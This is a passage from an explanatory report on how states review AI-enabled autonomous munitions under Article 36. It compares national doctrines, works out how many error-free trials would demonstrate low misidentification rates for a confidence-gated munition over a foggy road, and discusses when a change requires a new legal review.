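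### Where the doctrines differ

None of these texts sets a minimum confidence score. They differ in legal force and in whether people must be able to intervene after launch. The last column of the table applies each text to the munition over the road.

| Power | Type of text | Main safeguard against unreliable perception | If the radio link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Directive that binds ministry staff, with exceptions | Demonstrating safe behaviour outside design conditions | May continue if staff have shown that this is safe |
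| United States | Directive that binds the defence department, with waivers | Stopping or asking when the weapon cannot stay within its limits | May continue, unless a working link is one of its limits |
| France | Advisory opinion | Limits set by commanders after assessing the situation | May continue within those limits |
| Australia | Working paper | Safeguards throughout the weapon's life | Depends on the safeguards set earlier |
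| China | Working paper | Reliability, and people's ability to suspend the weapon at any time | No longer meets the description of an acceptable weapon |
| Russia | Working papers | Ability to intervene, in a form each state chooses | Depends on the form of control the state has chosen |
| NATO | Principles agreed by members | Testing within defined uses, and the ability to deactivate | Depends on whether the weapon can deactivate itself |

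China's working paper seems to set the strictest condition on lost communications links, but it does not bind Chinese commanders. The British rules are looser on lost links, but defence ministry staff have to follow them or justify an exception.

These differences matter when allies share weapons. JSP 936 requires the senior officer responsible for AI to be satisfied that AI developed abroad meets British policy before British forces use it. If Britain bought the munition from the United States, that officer would need to know how it behaved in fog during American tests. If the Americans had tested it only in clear air or would not share the results, Britain would have to run its own tests or manage the gap as an additional risk.

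## Does a confidence gate satisfy the duty to review new weapons?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A confidence gate, which lets a weapon fire only when its software's confidence exceeds a threshold, can help the weapon pass this review, but only for conditions in which engineers have measured its errors. Showing that errors are rare can take thousands of trials in each condition.

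### When a review is due and what it must answer

The duty covers weapons and other means and methods of warfare. It applies when a state first studies a new weapon, and again when the state develops, buys or adopts it. A government that is only funding research into a gated munition therefore already has to consider the law, although Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, accepts that a review at this stage can be less intensive than later ones.

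*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), written for the ICRC, explains that a weapon counts as new if it is new to the state acquiring it, even if other armies have used it for years. The buyer cannot rely on the manufacturer's legal opinion or on another state's review, and it should obtain the test data before it signs the contract.

The words "in some or all circumstances" mean that a reviewer cannot approve a weapon simply because it has one lawful use. Poison is always unlawful, but most weapons are lawful in some situations and unlawful in others, and the reviewer has to identify which. According to Lawand and colleagues, the reviewer can then demand changes to the weapon or approve it with restrictions, which should go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. If the munition over the foggy road can tell trucks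 from tanks in clear air but not in fog, the review has to address its use in fog.

States need to assess only a weapon's normal or expected use, since people can misuse almost any weapon. Deliberately sending the munition against a food convoy, for example, would be misuse. But a reviewer must still consider poor visibility, because flying the munition over a European road in winter fog is normal use. So is flying it against an enemy who puts out decoys.

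Buchan adds that Article 36 requires a legal assessment, not an ethical one or a judgement about efficiency. A reviewer could therefore approve a weapon that lacks meaningful human control, unless that lack would cause the weapon to break a legal rule.

### Who conducts reviews?

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. Even fewer have explained how they do it. By 2006, Lawand and colleagues had received the documents that set up review procedures in six countries (Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States). A SIPRI compendium (2017) described the procedures of nine countries, including Britain, Germany and Switzerland.

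Parties may ask one another how they conduct reviews, but they do not have to publish the results, and many states classify them, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a reviewer asked about the effects of fog. States have recently shared more about how they review autonomous weapons. The Australian government convened expert meetings on the subject in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the national practices that government experts presented at the third.

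The United States and Israel are the only states outside the Protocol known to conduct reviews, according to Buchan. The US set up its procedure in 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol. It treats reviews as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Still, the U.S. Department of Defense directive requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons, and these must check consistency with all applicable domestic and international law.

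Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the Protocol have a legal duty to review weapons. Lawand and colleagues say every state arguably does, because a state may not use unlawful weapons and has to find out which ones are unlawful. Buchan doubts that Article 36 itself has become customary law, since so many parties seem to ignore it and the US rejects the idea. He finds a firmer basis in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. But that duty is narrower, because it would require only a review against IHL before soldiers receive the weapon, not one during development, when engineers can still change the design cheaply.

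The US also reviews only weapons and weapon systems, Buchan explains, and not the other means and methods of warfare that Article 36 covers. A separate radar that the munition relied on in fog could therefore fall outside the review. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a targeting sensor belongs in the review of a missile system if it is a critical component. By that reasoning, a confidence gate belongs in the review of the munition because it determines whether the munition fires.

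### Why autonomy changes the reviewer's task

A lawyer reviewing an ordinary rifle asks whether any treaty bans it, whether its bullets cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it. The review doesn't cover whether a soldier will correctly tell a fighter from a farmer, because that is the soldier's responsibility in each attack. Damian Copeland, an Australian army colonel and lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) that traditional reviews normally for this reason leave out the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

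The munition over the road identifies targets itself, so if the reviewer does not assess distinction, it may not be assessed at all. Copeland proposes an additional "functional review" of the software. The reviewer lists the targeting tasks the software performs, the legal rule that governs each one, and the standard of performance the rule requires. The reviewer then obtains test data for the situations where the army expects to use the weapon, and decides how much human control is needed to keep its use lawful. The tests should use realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. They may show that a weapon can perform a task lawfully in one situation but not in another.

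Australia has included this step in its revised guide for reviewers and, as of March 2024, planned to test it over the next 12 to 24 months. Copeland wrote at the time that until recently no state had publicly disclosed how it reviews autonomous weapons.

Buchan gives an example similar to the foggy road. In tests, an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes accurately between combatants and civilians when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Buchan proposes that the reviewer give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in conditions where it can comply with the principle of distinction.

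A checklist helps only if the test results are not misleading. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a good record in tests "may be more luck than judgement". This can happen when software recognises the background instead of the vehicle, as in Shaya's radar experiments. A lawyer who saw only the high score on intact images would have had no reason to worry. Reviewers therefore need engineers who can find out what the software relies on.

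### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose engineers fly the munition, without its warhead, over civilian trucks in fog, and count how often the gate would have let it fire. Each truck is one trial. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

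(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies the rule to the invented road, where 950 civilian and 50 military vehicles pass, and to the stricter gate in fog, which flags 15 of the military vehicles. The last two columns show the worst case that the trials do not rule out.

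| Clean trials | Upper bound on the error rate | Civilian vehicles flagged, out of 950 | Military share of flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 28 | 35% |
| 300 | 1% | 9.4 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.8 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 94% |

A weapon could make no mistakes in a test on a hundred trucks and still mostly strike civilians. In the earlier example, the stricter gate wrongly passes 5 of the 950 civilian vehicles in fog. A munition with that error rate would have a 59% chance of making no errors in 100 trials.

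Showing that a munition's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error. All of them must involve civilian vehicles, because a trial with a tank measures only whether the munition misses real targets. One error would raise the requirement to about 4,700 trials. Even a munition with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would make at least one error in 3,000 trials about a quarter of the time.

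Each sensing condition needs its own trials. If the reviewer distinguishes ten, such as clear daylight, darkness, light fog, heavy fog, rain, snow, smoke, dust, jamming and decoys, the total rises to about 30,000. If only 3,000 trials were spread evenly over the ten and all were clean, the average error rate across the conditions would probably be below 0.1%, but the 300 trials in heavy fog would only show a rate below 1% there. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.1% in all ten conditions at once, the reviewer needs about 5,300 clean trials in each, or 53,000 altogether.

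Conditions also combine, as when smoke drifts across a road at dusk. No army could run thousands of trials for every combination, so a reviewer has to choose the most important ones to test and restrict the weapon's use in the rest.

### Can simulation supply the trials?

A computer can generate 30,000 images of trucks in fog overnight, but the calculation above assumes that trials are independent, and simulated ones may not be. Suppose engineers render 3,000 images from digital models of 30 trucks, and the software either recognises a given truck in every image or mistakes it for armour in every image. The 3,000 images then contain only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is almost 10% rather than 0.1%.

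Real trials can have the same problem. A single flight over a busy road might film hundreds of trucks, but all in the same fog, with the same cameras and against the same fields. The reviewer should ask how many different vehicles, places and days the tests covered, as well as how many images they produced.

A simulation can also repeat the same mistaken assumption in every trial. If its model of fog leaves out how wet metal looks to a heat-sensing camera, each new image repeats the omission. The gap between simulated and real conditions can be large. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, retraining on artificially darkened images barely helped with real night photographs.

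A simulated test also stops being independent once engineers use it to improve the software. If they adjust the confidence threshold until it rejects all 3,000 simulated trucks, the result shows only that the threshold fits those trucks. They need to test it on new trucks to learn whether it works.

States in the UN talks disagreed about simulation. According to the United Nations transcript of the GGE's last session, Ukraine considered realistic simulations central to evaluation and wanted them to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain suggested requiring simulations only when necessary, because other evidence may be enough. Stop Killer Robots had warned in March that realistic simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave but cannot reliably test more complex ones.

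Simulating complex systems is still useful, and this warning goes too far if it means otherwise. A simulated failure is good evidence of a weakness if the scene is realistic, and engineers can search for failures in rare or dangerous situations that they could never stage on a test range. A long run of simulated successes is much weaker evidence of safety. Engineers can strengthen it by running some of the same scenarios on a real range and checking that the software makes the same mistakes there, but the reviewer should not pool simulated and real trials as if they were equivalent.

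### The gate as a safety mechanism

Supporters of the gate can argue that Article 36 encourages this kind of solution. Under Swedish rules quoted by Lawand and colleagues, the reviewing body must urge changes in construction, alternative projects or limits on use when a weapon does not meet the requirements of IHL. A gate is a change in construction that makes the munition hold fire in many doubtful cases instead of striking whatever the software labels as armour, so a weapon that would have failed the review without a gate might pass with one.

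The argument is strongest on whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. Additional Protocol I bans attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. A munition that usually distinguishes armour from trucks in clear air and rarely fires when its confidence score is low probably falls outside that ban. The law does not require other weapons to be perfect either. Shells land off target and missiles malfunction, and reviewers approve them if the failure rates are acceptable for their expected use.

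However, the comparison with other safety mechanisms is flawed because a confidence gate takes its score from the software whose mistakes it is supposed to catch. The fuze of an artillery shell, by contrast, keeps the shell from exploding until it has left the gun, and works the same way whatever the target. If confidence stays high while accuracy falls, as in the cloud tests by Lehmann and colleagues, the gate is likely to fail when the classifier does. The reviewer cannot know how often this will happen in untested conditions.

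An instrument that measures visibility and blocks the weapon when visibility falls below a set limit is closer to a true safety mechanism than a confidence gate is, because misidentifying a truck cannot affect the instrument's reading. A reviewer could test the instrument separately with far fewer trials. The munition would still need the confidence gate in clear air, and the reviewer would still need error counts for the gate.

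Buchan suggests stronger restrictions when experts cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. The reviewer could limit the system to defence, or to stable and predictable environments, or require direct human control at all times. The munition as designed meets none of these conditions, since it is meant for attack, shares its road with civilian traffic and keeps searching after the radio link drops. Buchan writes that if such restrictions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to conclude that nobody can use the weapon lawfully.

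Even when a gate works well, the review is also limited because it assesses what the weapon can do in general, often years before anyone launches it, and cannot establish who will be on the road during a particular attack. Lawand and colleagues explain that commanders usually apply rules such as proportionality case by case, but that reviewers should consider these rules as far as a weapon's characteristics and foreseeable effects allow. A commander who launches an approved munition therefore still has to verify targets and take the other precautions described earlier. Approval helps with this by showing which conditions the tests covered, but it does not permit every attack.

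The campaign group Article 36 (2016) reported that civil society organisations and a small number of states questioned whether improving national reviews was the best approach to autonomous weapons. Because each state reviews in private and by its own standard, two states could examine the same munition and test results, and one could approve it for use on foggy roads while the other banned that use. International rules could narrow that difference, but somebody would still need to examine the test results.

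### When does a change require a new review?

Approval applies to the weapon the reviewer examined. Lawand and colleagues hold that a state must review a weapon again if it is modified after approval, and should do so when new evidence emerges about its performance or effects. Belgium's rules send a weapon back to the reviewing committee when there is relevant new information, and Norway's require a new assessment if circumstances change significantly.

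Buchan would require a new review only for a "material" change. In his examples, making an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel does not materially affect how it works, but altering defensive software so that it pursues an enemy into the enemy's own networks does. He rejects the view, which he attributes to Australia and to Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders (2023), that reviews should continue throughout a weapon's life. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Copeland explains that such a system would involve advising the designers, deciding on legality before use, and monitoring legality while the weapon is in service.

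The same disagreement arose in the GGE over changes to how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The draft required a further review for changes with a "substantial" effect, a term that worried Mexico, Belgium and others. According to the United Nations transcript, Britain preferred "material", which it said was more familiar to reviewers. Some delegations wanted to delete the whole clause. For a confidence gate, the adjective matters less than whether people recognise that a small edit to a settings file can count as a change to the weapon.

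| Change to the munition | New review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the threshold | Yes, unless tests and approval already cover the lower value | More trucks may pass the gate |
| Raising the threshold | Usually not | Fewer vehicles of every kind pass |
| Retraining the software | Yes, in most cases | The new version may make different mistakes |
| Using it in a region with different vehicles or weather | Yes, if the approval did not cover such conditions | The expected use has changed |
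| Discovering a decoy that reliably fools it | Yes | New evidence about its performance |
| Replacing the battery with a lighter one | No | Target identification stays the same |

Raising the threshold cannot increase the number of vehicles that pass at a given look, because any vehicle that clears the higher threshold would also have cleared the lower one. A reviewer can therefore approve a range of settings at once. If 3,000 trials at the lowest threshold produce no errors, the resulting upper limit on the error rate also applies at every higher threshold. But the share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles can still rise. Suppose that raising the threshold in fog cuts the number of flagged military vehicles from 15 to 2 and the number of flagged civilian vehicles from 5 to 3. Fewer strikes would hit civilian vehicles, but their share of all strikes would rise from one in four to three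 in five. If the legal standard depends on how likely a target is to be military, a higher threshold could violate it.

Retraining is harder to deal with. The clean trials tested the old version of the software, and the new one may misidentify a truck that the old one recognised. Engineers can save flying time by running recordings from earlier trials through the new version, as long as they did not use those recordings to retrain it. But an army that retrains every month to keep up with enemy decoys is unlikely to collect 30,000 new trials each time. Buchan's approach and Australia's would then require much the same reviews, because nearly every update could be material. The reviewer might set a standard test for every update and reserve a full review for updates that fail it or add new targets.

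Buchan's test of a material change to the weapon does not clearly cover a new environment, because the weapon itself stays the same. The British defence ministry's 2016 paper, which Buchan quotes, more broadly requires further review after any change in a system's "use or capability". That rule is better for machine perception. Software that worked on dry roads in summer does not change in winter fog, but the finding that it was lawful depended on the summer test results. No new review is needed if the approval already covers fog, and the commander may not launch if the approval excludes it.

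US rules on testing partly address the same problem. Besides the monitoring described earlier, the U.S. Department of Defense directive may require testers to repeat operational tests of the whole system after changes to how it moves between operating states. A confidence gate controls the step from searching to attacking, so changing its threshold arguably counts as such a change. These rules cover testing, so a lawyer would still have to judge whether the new results change the conclusion about legality.

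### What would a reviewer need for the foggy road?

Lawand and colleagues list technical facts that every reviewer should examine, including the accuracy and failure rate of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon covers, and whether its users can confine its effects to the target. They also think reviewers should be able to order tests themselves. The table adapts these points, and Copeland's steps for a functional review, to a munition with a confidence gate.

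| What the reviewer needs | For the munition over the road |
|---|---|
| A realistic account of its expected use | Roads shared with civilian trucks, winter fog, jamming and decoys |
| The exact design under review | Both cameras, the software version, the threshold, and what the munition does below it |
| Errors with civilian vehicles in each condition | Separate counts for clear air and several densities of fog, with the number of independent trials |
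| Evidence about the confidence scores | Tests showing that confidence falls when accuracy does |
| Its behaviour when something fails | Results of cutting the radio link, spoofing the navigation and obscuring each camera |
| Limits that a commander can apply | Minimum visibility, maximum civilian traffic, area and flight time |
| Events that reopen the review | New software, a lower threshold, a new region or a mistaken strike |

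Most of these items are matters of fact, but the reviewer also has to choose the minimum probability that a flagged vehicle is military, and the law gives no percentage. Let s be the share of military vehicles that the munition flags, f the share of civilian vehicles it flags, and r the number of civilian vehicles on the road for each military one. The military share of flagged vehicles is then s / (s + f·r). This share is at least 50% when r is no more than s/f, and at least 95% when r is no more than s/(19f). The table gives both limits for the invented munition.

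| Conditions | Most civilian vehicles per military one, if 50% of flagged vehicles must be military | The same limit, if 95% must be military |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 95 | 5 |
| Fog, original gate | 12 | 0.6 |
| Fog, stricter gate | 57 | 3 |

Nineteen civilian vehicles use the road for each military one. A reviewer who required only that a target be more likely military than not could approve the munition for this road in clear air, and in fog only with the stricter gate. A reviewer who had the same test results but required a 95% probability that the target was military would have to refuse in all three cases. For this road, the choice of legal standard affects the outcome more than the gate does.

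The 95% reviewer could still approve the munition for clear air where civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by no more than five to one, and rule out fog until better results are available. A separate instrument would enforce the minimum visibility, and the munition would abort if it lost its link, because nobody could then update it if more trucks arrived. The rules of engagement would state each limit in terms a commander could check before launch.

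The traffic limit would be the hardest to apply. In the example, the commander's reports of enemy vehicles are several hours old, and the commander has no recent count of the trucks. The commander would need a current view of the road, perhaps from another drone, before launching under this approval. If the trucks still outnumbered the armour by 19 to one, the approval would not cover the attack even on a clear morning.
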